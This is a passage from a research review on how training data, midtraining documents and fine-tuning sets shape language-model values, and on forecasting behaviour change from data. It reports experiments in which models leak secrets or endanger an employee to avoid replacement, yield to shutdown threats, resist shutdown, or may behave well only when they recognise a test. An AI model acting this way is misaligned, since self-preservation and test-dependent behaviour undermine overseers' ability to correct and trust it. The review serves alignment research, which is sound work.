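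The evidence for salience in the larger model is incomplete, however, because the untreated copy had no extra training. The treated copies therefore differ from it in the amount of text as well as the subject. A fourth copy, trained on 340 million tokens of synthetic text about an unrelated subject such as bridge inspection, would show whether the subject matters. A fifth, trained on explanations of AI safety in which no AI makes a choice, would test salience without depiction. It is also unclear where the model would learn its good behaviour, since the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The model's scores improved on six of the seven chat tests during that training, but nobody has established why.

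Another possibility is that the documents taught the models to recognise a test. They describe AIs under observation in staged dilemmas, much like the scenarios in the evaluations, so the models may behave better only when a situation looks like a test. OpenAI lists this as something to measure in future work.

The two kinds of document might also have produced similar results because the models were trained on too few synthetic tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million may be too few, and Tice's models with documents throughout training had about 16 times as many. But 340 million was enough to separate the models on the two-choice questions, and the smaller models changed dramatically after only 500 million. If the amount of text is the explanation, then changing behavior on agentic tasks takes much more of it than shifting answers to familiar questions. An experiment with several amounts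 could show whether the agentic results begin to differ as the amount grows.

Earlier insertion is the other candidate. OpenAI used midtraining because developers can test it more cheaply than a change to pretraining, but notes that earlier documents might have a more lasting effect. Results from the smaller models give limited support to this possibility. The final rate was 13% with aligned documents throughout pretraining and 15% when they came last, but the first approach used ten times as much synthetic text. Moving misaligned documents earlier reversed the direction of their effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effects of early text simply last longer.

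The member of Tice's team who responded to the study found it somewhat encouraging, because chat scores improved, capabilities were unchanged, and scores rose on the few agentic tests that the documents had targeted most directly. They also noted that the team had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and that better documents might do more. This is a fair defence of the method, but a developer would still need to know in advance which documents are better, and a label for how they depict AI was not enough to identify them.

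Other commenters questioned what such experiments can reveal about more capable systems. One argued that a model kept ignorant of reward hacking may draw worse conclusions about itself if training later rewards it for hacking, so filtering could look good on a first test and do damage afterward. Another argued that a capable agent has reason to seek power regardless of what it has read, because power is useful for almost any goal, and that good role models would mainly hide early signs of power-seeking. Neither objection has been tested on these models. O'Brien thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure whether it is the most salient risk.

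### Later tests with other documents

The results since then depend heavily on what the documents contain and what training follows. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that discuss its own specification, which states how its developer wants it to behave, and then applied alignment fine-tuning. They report a substantial reduction in misaligned behaviour on agentic tasks. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's study, which used documents about fictional AIs and did no alignment training afterwards.

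*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested how robust such effects are in models with up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. The models assign ships to trade routes. One set of midtraining documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another describes dispatchers who maximise profit. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, so the examples alone could not show which motive was intended.

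When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter in 90% of cases after reading about charter-followers, and chose profit in 92% after reading about profit-seekers. The documents predicted behaviour very well in this test. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the model that read mostly about charter-followers followed the charter in 13% of cases, and the one that read mostly about profit-seekers chose profit in 46%.

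The documents also had less effect on how often models followed rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared only in midtraining, and the largest model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. A 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 26% to 37%. A separate experiment replaced supervised examples with reinforcement learning. In a version where the model answered without reasoning first, this change cut the documents' effect from 34 points to 8.

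In conversation, the charter model with 2% conflicting examples was almost indistinguishable from the one without them. Its answers about the rules were equally accurate, and they were about as likely to favor the rules over profit. When assigning ships, however, it chose profit most of the time.

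## Continued pretraining on text written to carry a value

In the ship-dispatching experiments, Baines and colleagues knew which motive each document described because they had asked a model to write about that motive. Developers who score web pages can't be that sure what each page conveys. A web filter that changes nothing may have missed the important documents, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. When researchers write the documents to carry a value, or check them one at a time, a failure can't be the result of a noisy scorer.

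The moral education articles in the SafeLM recipe also carried a known value, but the recipe included several other changes. Three projects from 2026 better isolate the effect of such text by using continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on plain documents. Every arm of an experiment can start from the same weights, so differences between pretraining runs cancel out. The remaining standard error for a difference between two single models is about 3 points, based on a rough calculation from Chang and colleagues' refusal results, though other tests may be noisier.

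### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose animal welfare partly because developers give it little attention, so other safety training is less likely to interfere. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, write a few thousand documents from a template that combines 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and eight document types, such as policy memos and news articles. The template includes a claimed research finding that an AI trained to be a good assistant comes to care about non-human beings without being taught to. It also calls for realistic statistics, so the documents are full of invented results. The documents present concern for welfare as something competent institutions practise because it works, with no instruction to care about animals, and they often repeat the same phrases.

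The test, ANIMA, has 26 questions, such as whether to bring a newly discovered deep-sea species back to the laboratory. A judge model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, including whether it suggests less harmful alternatives and whether it identifies effects on animals that aren't mentioned in the question.

The main comparison used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through post-training. The copy trained on the documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs with pro-animal answers scored 40.4%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the first copy trained on 5.12 million tokens and the second on only 0.19 million. The answers in the pairs also averaged 74 tokens, while documents could run to 2,500. If the second copy learned to answer briefly, it would have met fewer of the judge's criteria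 regardless of its values. Comparing answers of equal length would show how much of the 36-point gap comes from answer length.

The judge is another weak point, because it is the same Gemini model that wrote the documents. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the template to three models, training on Gemini's documents gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast's. They suggest that Gemini writes better data for this purpose, but the judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. Each score comes from one training run. Whatever the reason, the scores differed by up to 9.4 points even though all three sets of documents were meant to carry the same value, so a label for that value could not have predicted the difference.

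A better-controlled experiment compared the animal documents with documents about urban density, written by the same model through the same pipeline. After further training on 5,000 unrelated question-and-answer pairs, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the urban-density model scored 44.8%. Document length and the judge's preference for Gemini's style should affect both models about equally, so this 11-point difference is the best estimate of the content's effect. It is well above the rough standard error of 3 points. But the two sets of documents differ in subject as well as in the value they carry. A model trained on thousands of pages about animals may mention animals more often, which would raise its ANIMA score. Documents about farming or zoology that express no concern for welfare would be a stricter control.

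Unrelated fine-tuning quickly reduced the documents' lead over the question-and-answer pairs. After 2,500 examples, the model trained on documents scored 47.9% and the question-and-answer model 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. The paper's abstract says that the advantage disappeared, but its introduction lists increases that survive conventional fine-tuning among the main contributions. Both statements have some support. Nearly a third of the convergence came from the question-and-answer model, whose score rose by 11 points during the unrelated fine-tuning. The animal documents also kept their lead over the urban-density documents after 5,000 unrelated examples. Some of the effect therefore probably lasted, although 5,000 examples is far fewer than the 2.15 million conversations that Tice and colleagues used in post-training.

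The animal-document models also showed more compassion for people than the urban-density models did, before and after instruction tuning, although the documents never mention humans. This would be an important kind of generalisation, but the evidence is weak because the benchmark lists only five questions about human compassion, and models with so little instruction training often drifted into gibberish. The animal-document models also deferred less to users and were more reluctant to accept changes to their values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh take this as a sign that the documents may make models less corrigible (less willing to accept correction), but a standard corrigibility benchmark showed no change.

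ANIMA's questions don't look like the training documents, but they cover some of the same subjects. One sample document is a planning memo that claims the displacement of urban foxes fell by 65%, and one question is about how a city should relocate the foxes in its park.

### Cases from real research papers

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, avoided invented evidence by having Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite real research papers as short cases about decisions. The cases concern three factual claims: that people and ecosystems depend on each other, that destroying a living system permanently removes options, and that AI systems depend on people and nature. Northen and Wang excluded any document that treats human absence or hardship as a good outcome.

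A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, checked whether each case was relevant and labelled its polarity, meaning whether it supports the claims, contradicts them or is neutral. Northen and Wang turned 934 of the 2,653 cases that passed into training documents: 780 supporting, 78 contradicting and 76 neutral. They kept some contradicting cases partly so that the trained model would not learn that caution is always right. The polarity label is a simple document value score, but nobody tested whether it predicts behaviour by training one model on supporting cases and another on contradicting ones.

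The mixture came to 11.97 million tokens, including replay text, which is general material that helps a model keep its existing abilities. Some of the replay text appears to come from the team's earlier project on how models regard biological systems, so the 934 cases may not be the only text in the mixture that carries the value.

Northen and Wang trained five models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. All five appear to have been through post-training before this, so the results can't show whether the effect would survive later post-training. Two tests put the models under increasing pressure, up to a threat to shut them down. In the allocation test, a model divides a quota between a harmful source and a harmless one. The multiple-choice test has 22 scenarios with irreversible harm. Its score is roughly the average share of harmful choices across six levels of pressure.

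| Model | Harmful allocations, before | After | Multiple-choice score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0.545 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 105 of 300 | 3 of 300 | 0.555 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 of 300 | 0 of 297 | 0.209 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 109 of 300 | 85 of 300 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
| Phi-4 | 52 of 300 | 6 of 300 | 0.418 | 0.373 |

The results for Qwen3.6, Qwen3-30B and Phi-4 come from an earlier version of the corpus. Harmful choices fell on both tests in all five models, but how far they fell depended heavily on the test. Phi-4 nearly stopped making harmful allocations, yet at the highest pressure it still chose a harmful option in all 22 multiple-choice scenarios. Qwen3-30B showed the opposite pattern, so the ranking of these two models reverses from one test to the other.

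The 300 allocations also provide less information than 300 independent ones would, because they come from five scenarios at six levels of pressure, with ten samples each, and repeated samples from these models usually agree. Llama's 70 harmful allocations, for example, could come from three scenarios that produced harmful allocations in all ten samples at the second-highest level and four that did so at the highest. Each model also had only one training run.

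Other abilities and dispositions changed little. Qwen3.6's accuracy on a truthfulness test stayed at 44.2%, and scores on 50 MMLU questions moved by no more than 4 points, though both tests are too small to detect modest changes. In one allocation scenario, protecting ecosystems conflicts with feeding hungry children, and the correct choice is to use the harmful source. No model underfed the children, before or after training.

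The two main tests resemble the corpus because they also concern decisions with ecological costs. Northen and Wang therefore wrote 47 loan and insurance proposals that describe a site without naming the harm. For instance, drainable peat appears as black, spongy ground that shakes underfoot. Qwen3.6 had to approve or decline each proposal and write a memo explaining why. The results below show how often it declined the 27 proposals with serious ecological harm.

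| Instructions | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 99% | 74% |
| Approve loans or be decommissioned | 16% | 72% |
| The same threat, plus an order to talk green but follow the numbers | 4% | 53% |

The original model identified the harm in nearly every case, and when it approved under threat, it usually cited the threat or the target in its memos. Training on the cases made the model's decisions much less sensitive to pressure. This is good evidence that the change extends beyond the format of the training text.

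The training also had drawbacks. Under the threat, the trained model declined 20% of sound proposals, while the original declined none. A judge flagged invented facts, such as consultations that never took place, in about a quarter of the trained model's responses and about a sixth of the original's. When asked to write persuasive pieces for the same projects, the trained model openly devoted only 2% of its words to other concerns, compared with 16% for the original.

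Northen and Wang made a neutral corpus that matches the ecological cases in number, length, style and reasoning but contains no living systems. They tested it only on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and with a different measure, how often the model finds an option that leaves people, nature and AI all intact. The original model found one in 22 of 40 scenarios, the model trained on the ecological cases in 33, and the model trained on the neutral cases in 17. The gap between 33 and 17 is large enough that the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain it. The fall from 22 to 17 is only about one standard error, so it doesn't show that training on neutral text lowers the score.

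The larger models have no such control, and Northen and Wang accept that any continued pretraining might have changed how Qwen3.6 responds to pressure. For example, training an assistant on plain documents could make it follow instructions less closely. The threats and the order to talk green are both instructions in the system prompt, so a less obedient model would look more principled. Giving both models harmless but inconvenient instructions would test this.

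### The same examples under two specifications

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li et al., Anthropic) tested whether documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that explain the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two Llama 3.1 8B base models, each on documents about a different specification, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations expressing those preferences.

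After training, the first model favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models received synthetic documents and the same fine-tuning, so adding text can't by itself explain the difference. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four seeds, which makes their result better replicated than those of the other two projects. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and cheese conversations together.

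They then wrote a specification about self-preservation, including why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They midtrained two larger models on documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on ordinary one-question conversations. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent that. The combined training lowered the average misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, gave rates of 48% and 14%.

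A long task with tools has little in common with an article about a specification, so copying the format can't explain the improvement. The subject matches closely, because the specification addresses the motives that the test is designed to provoke. For this test, the project's blog post doesn't describe a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of neutral text.

Li and colleagues partly fill that gap by comparing three versions of a specification with the same five rules. One version stated only the rules, one added reasons and one added detailed subrules, and they trained models on equal amounts of data for each. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety rules to justify harm at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. A scorer that measured only which rules a document supports could give all three sets of data the same score, even though they produced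 different behaviour.

The documents' advantage may also depend on how much fine-tuning follows. With few examples, a model trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same result. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment without any documents. At that point the test could no longer distinguish the two methods. This scaling experiment used only one seed.

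Anthropic's later work gives some reason to expect lasting effects. According to Baines and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a constitution improved behaviour on agentic tests and that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. In Baines and colleagues' own experiments, however, a few conflicting examples largely undid the effect of their documents. After reinforcement learning, one dispatcher model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose profit.

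### Would scored web pages do the same?

All three projects changed behaviour, so text chosen for the value it carries can give a model a matching disposition, at least when the text is added late in training. It is much less certain that a scorer could find web pages with the same effect.

The documents that worked in the first two projects contain little open moralising. Many of Northen and Wang's cases are dry accounts of fisheries or soil, which a scorer that looks for moral language might rate as neutral. It would give higher scores to pages that praise nature or condemn cruelty, but none of these experiments tested such pages. OpenAI trained on documents about fictional AIs and got negative results on chat and agentic tests, which also suggests that a matching label doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour.

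The synthetic sets are also unusually consistent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases and the link between compassion and success. Web pages that score well for concern about animals would include charity appeals, veterinary advice and arguments about meat, and they would often disagree about what that concern requires. The 2% of conflicting examples in the dispatcher experiments were in the fine-tuning data, so we can't infer from them how much disagreement in a pretraining corpus would be too much, but they are some reason to worry about disagreement among web pages.

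Natural pages may also lack demonstrations. Baines and colleagues removed the documents that showed a dispatcher applying two of the charter's rules and replaced them with the same number of tokens of general description. The models then followed those two rules less often. A page that approves of honesty may therefore teach a model less honesty than one in which somebody acts honestly to their own disadvantage, even if both get the same score.

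Northen and Wang's pool of papers could provide a direct test. One model could train on the original text of papers labelled as supporting their claims, another on papers labelled as contradicting them, and a third on rewritten versions of the supporting papers. If the first two behaved alike and only the third changed, the rewriting would be responsible, and the polarity label would not predict how a model behaves after training on natural text. The main obstacle is that, at the rate found in the 934 training documents, the full pool of 2,653 cases would contain only about 220 contradicting papers.

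## Forecasting a model's change from its training data

All the tests of document scores so far have required training a model and then measuring its behaviour. If researchers could forecast the behaviour from the data, a developer could check a training set before paying to train on it. Several projects from 2026 attempt such forecasts for fine-tuning. They train an existing assistant on a small set of examples, often all of one kind, and compare the change in its behaviour with a forecast. The results bear on pretraining only by analogy, because a base model starts from random weights and is trained on a vast mixture in which any one kind of text is diluted.

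Some of these forecasts score a document d from its text alone, written s(d), as the toxicity and harm scores do. Others also use the model M that will train on the text, written s(d, M), so the same document can score differently for two models. The influence estimates in *IF-GUIDE* were an early example of a model-relative score.

### What a reader can foresee

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people and language models can predict a model's change in behaviour by reading its training data. They built 6,575 small fine-tuning sets that look ordinary but each produce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed. Such side effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later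 found to have increased dishonesty.

One of their four methods repeatedly selects and edits descriptions of possible datasets. Language models write the short descriptions and turn each one into about 150 questions and answers. The researchers train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set and measure how often it shows the target behaviour. Judge models rate how natural the data look and how hard it is to guess the target behaviour from them. The researchers keep the best descriptions, and a language model edits them slightly for the next round. The four methods produced 9,119 candidates, and 72% of them still raised the target behaviour when a stronger judge not used in the search scored the answers again. One surviving set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

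Three GPT-5.6 models then read each dataset and chose its side effect from a list of the eight behaviours. At least one of them chose the target behaviour for about 80% of the datasets. This is a lenient standard, since three independent random guesses would include the target 33% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 suggested four possible side effects for each dataset without a list, and at least one matched the target for 81%.

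The miss rates can't be applied to ordinary training data, because the search favoured datasets whose effects judges failed to identify. The effects of data that nobody has optimised this way may be easier to forecast, but a developer has no list of eight behaviours to choose from.

Ye and colleagues also tested 21 machine-learning researchers on 64 of the datasets. The researchers named a behaviour that the dataset produced in 63% of trials, and the best language model did so in 86%. Random guessing would score 50%, because many datasets produce several behaviours. About 67% of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so a person who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers.

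On a stricter measure that counts only the behaviour each dataset was designed to produce, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the language model 57%, compared with 12.5% by chance. A language model can therefore learn a good deal from the text, but it still missed the designed effect 43% of the time.

The effects that readers missed also depended more on the model. Ye and colleagues trained five other models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the same datasets. Side effects that the GPT models had predicted correctly appeared in all five models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for those that all three GPT models had missed. Noise may explain part of this gap, since some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the researchers repeated the training. But the gap still gives some reason to look for the missing information in the model.

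### Running the data through the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a forecasting method that uses the model without training it. They tested it on datasets that make a model favour a particular animal, place or leader without apparently mentioning it. After fine-tuning the model, they asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and counted how often its answer named the favourite.

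The forecast has four steps:

1. Run each of the n training examples through the original model. At each layer, record the hidden state hᵢ at the last token, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the network.
2. Average these states over the dataset: h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n.
3. Put the test question to the original model, and add a multiple of that average to its internal activity a at every layer: a′ = a + αh.
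4. Count how often the altered model names the favourite. That rate is the forecast.

The method doesn't change any weights, so it takes little compute. For the panda dataset and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it took 449 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that 23.2% of answers would name the panda, and after training 63.4% did. A keyword search and a GPT-4o reading of the data both gave 0%. This was almost inevitable, because Wang and colleagues had already used keyword filters, language models and human annotators to remove any examples with a visible link to the panda. The comparison therefore shows that text-only checks miss what similar checks have already failed to remove, but it is weak evidence of how they perform on unscreened data.

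The results for Qwen3-14B show how much the forecasts can miss.

| Favourite | Original model | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

All four forecasts are 7 to 13 points above the original rate, but the actual changes after training range from a 72-point fall to an 89-point rise. The method forecast almost the same increase for the panda and for Reagan, and did not indicate that one would dominate the model's answers.

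The choice of α makes the forecasts even less convincing. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which appears to mean the highest rate. For one set of harmless instructions, an α of 1 predicted 46.9% unsafe answers and an α of 2 predicted 52.1%. They reported the second figure, although actual training produced 44.9%. An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so choosing the highest rate can never predict a fall. A real forecast would require fixing α in advance, perhaps by tuning it on other datasets.

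The method also did poorly at ranking datasets by safety. Its forecasts put two sets of ordinary instructions above two sets of code, and training produced the opposite order. But the unsafe rates after training ranged only from 41.9% to 47.9%, so noise could account for that order.

The method would have two other limitations on web text. Every example in the biased sets carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues expect forecasting to be harder when biased examples are mixed with normal ones. In a pretraining corpus, a few harmful pages would barely shift an average over billions. The method also gives one forecast for a whole dataset, but filtering requires deciding which pages to remove. Wang and colleagues leave scores for individual examples to future work.

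### Trait directions

Another approach measures the model's internal activity along a direction that stands for one trait. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) builds such a direction by giving a model 30 questions under each of five prompts that bring out the trait and five that bring out its opposite. This gives 150 activations, or snapshots of internal activity, on each side. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages, the trait direction is

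d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

For any other activation h, the projection h · d measures how far h lies along the direction d. The monitoring study measures this at successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, so it can detect a change as it happens but doesn't forecast one from the data.

Ye and colleagues list *Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) among the interpretability methods that can screen data before training. In principle, a researcher could run the original model over a page, measure the model's activity along d, and use that projection as a model-relative document score. The score would cover only traits that already have a direction. It might also confuse a page that discusses fraud with one that teaches a model to commit it. HarmFormer had difficulty with the same distinction for hate and violence.

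### The first training step

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, forecasts change from the first update that training would make to the weights. The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and data of the kind that produces emergent misalignment. Each test question qᵢ has a misaligned answer and an aligned one of similar length, and the margin between them is

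Mᵢ = log p(misaligned answer | qᵢ) − log p(aligned answer | qᵢ).

Let u be the direction of the first weight update on a dataset, and ∇Mᵢ the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the margin fastest. The forecast for question i is

Rᵢ = ∇Mᵢ · u.

A positive value means the first step makes the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one. Nadaf then trained for up to 375 steps and compared the forecasts with the measured changes in the margin. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.80.

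Each of these figures compares groups of test questions within a single dataset. They show that the first step can identify the questions on which the model will change most, but they are weaker evidence for forecasting from data than they seem. Nadaf acknowledges that the forecast mostly captures how easily each margin moves, whichever of the datasets the model trains on.

The score did badly at comparing datasets, which is what a developer choosing between them needs to do. Insecure code scored higher than the same code presented as teaching material in 69% of question groups, as expected, but a set of ordinary chat scored higher than the insecure code. After training, a judge model graded the models' free-form answers. It rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned for models trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The expected ranking of these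 two datasets therefore did not carry over to what the models wrote.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also forecast which test questions a model would give misaligned answers to after fine-tuning. A simple statistical model based on the network's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. It did not predict which dataset would reduce alignment the most.

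Their other experiments show why even a good data score could be incomplete. They trained one model on the same risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Runs that fitted the advice more closely tended to produce more misaligned models, with a correlation of 0.84 between training loss and alignment on the largest set of harmfulness questions. A score based only on the data and the original model would give all these runs the same forecast, so the score would also have to account for how the developer intends to train.

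### From one trait to another

Developers care about many dispositions, but a document score usually measures only one value. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied what happens to other traits when a model learns one. They fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time and measured the effect on 24 traits, including honesty-related, antisocial and self-protective ones. They then compared several ways of forecasting the side effects.

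| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecast of its own changes | 0.23 |

Claude made its forecasts from a description of the experiment and the definitions of the traits. Experiments on models predicted much more than reasoning about the traits did, even when the experiment only involved prompting a model. The best forecast required fine-tuning another model, which saves money only if that model is cheaper to train. Results from a small substitute model can also be misleading, as they would have been for the early reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

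Some of the side effects should worry anyone who relies on a single ethics score. Training on cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, in units based on the spread of scores on each trait. Training on deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties and rules, increased self-preservation by 0.57, and training on virtue ethics increased spitefulness by 0.56. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but all three effects were positive in all three models. A developer could therefore use a scorer that correctly identifies text expressing a virtue and still wrongly predict how training on that text will change the model's other dispositions.

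### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from text that has no apparent connection to the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model in its prompt that it loves dragons, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal.

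Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, using three seeds per setting. Averaged over several animals, the probability that the student named the teacher's favourite rose by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.03 points after training on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. The rise ranged from 9.1 points in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to none in the smallest one. When the teachers wrote worked solutions to mathematics problems instead, the rise in Gemma 3 4B was 13.3 points.

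This is the limiting case for document value scores. Let D₁ be the numbers from the teacher that loves dragons and D₂ the numbers from the neutral teacher. Any scorer that rates meaning gives both sets the same score, so

S(D₁) − S(D₂) = 0, while B(D₁) − B(D₂) > 0,

where B is now the rate at which the student names the dragon. More careful raters or a larger scorer would not help, because a list of numbers expresses no value for them to rate.

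A statistical classifier might still learn to tell the two sets of numbers apart, but to predict their effect it would also need to know which model will be trained on them. According to Yanagisawa and colleagues, the original work by Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only when teacher and student started from the same weights. If so, the same dataset changes one student but not another, and no score computed from the text alone can be right about both. Wang and colleagues cite later evidence that such biases can sometimes transfer between model families, which makes the limit less strict in practice but doesn't remove it.

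Most web pages pose little risk of this kind to a new base model, because neither the people nor the models that wrote them share its starting weights. The risk seems greater in midtraining, if a developer trains a model on synthetic text written by a version of the same model. There is also little evidence so far that dangerous traits transfer this way. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transmit misalignment through unrelated text, so their results mainly concern preferences and style.

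### Drift without the trait

Traits can also change when the training data contain no trait signal. In the neutral runs of Yanagisawa and colleagues, the probability of naming a given animal rose for some animals, fell for others and sometimes spiked before returning. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.87 for number lists and 0.83 for mathematics solutions. This is partly expected, because a probability close to zero has little room to move. The starting probability predicts how much a trait will fluctuate, but not whether it will rise or fall.

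Drift can also have a consistent direction. Hunter and colleagues found that their models changed in characteristic ways whichever trait they were learning, and that Qwen3.5-9B moved towards its own base model. Fine-tuning on almost anything, including well-rated text, may therefore undo part of an assistant's post-training, much as mathematics training did to the SafeLM models. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, the models showed broad misalignment, though less than models fine-tuned on the most downvoted answers to the same questions. The votes ranked the two datasets correctly, but a high vote count did not mean that an answer was safe to train on.

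Drift can reverse the apparent effect of a dataset. After training on the New York City data, Qwen3-14B's preference for the city fell from 75.8% to 3.4%, but training on ordinary comparison data lowered it further, to 0.8%. Relative to that control, the New York data raised the preference by 2.6 points, in the direction Wang and colleagues had forecast, though the rise is small enough to be noise.

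The change from the original model M to the model M_D trained on dataset D therefore has two parts. If M₀ is the same model after an equal amount of training on neutral data, then

B(M_D) − B(M) = [B(M₀) − B(M)] + [B(M_D) − B(M₀)].

The first bracket is drift, and the second is the effect of what distinguishes D from neutral text. We can reasonably expect a document value score to forecast only the second. Users experience the sum of the two, so a developer who wants to forecast the finished model's behaviour has to estimate drift separately. Because drift varies from run to run, this requires several training runs on neutral text.
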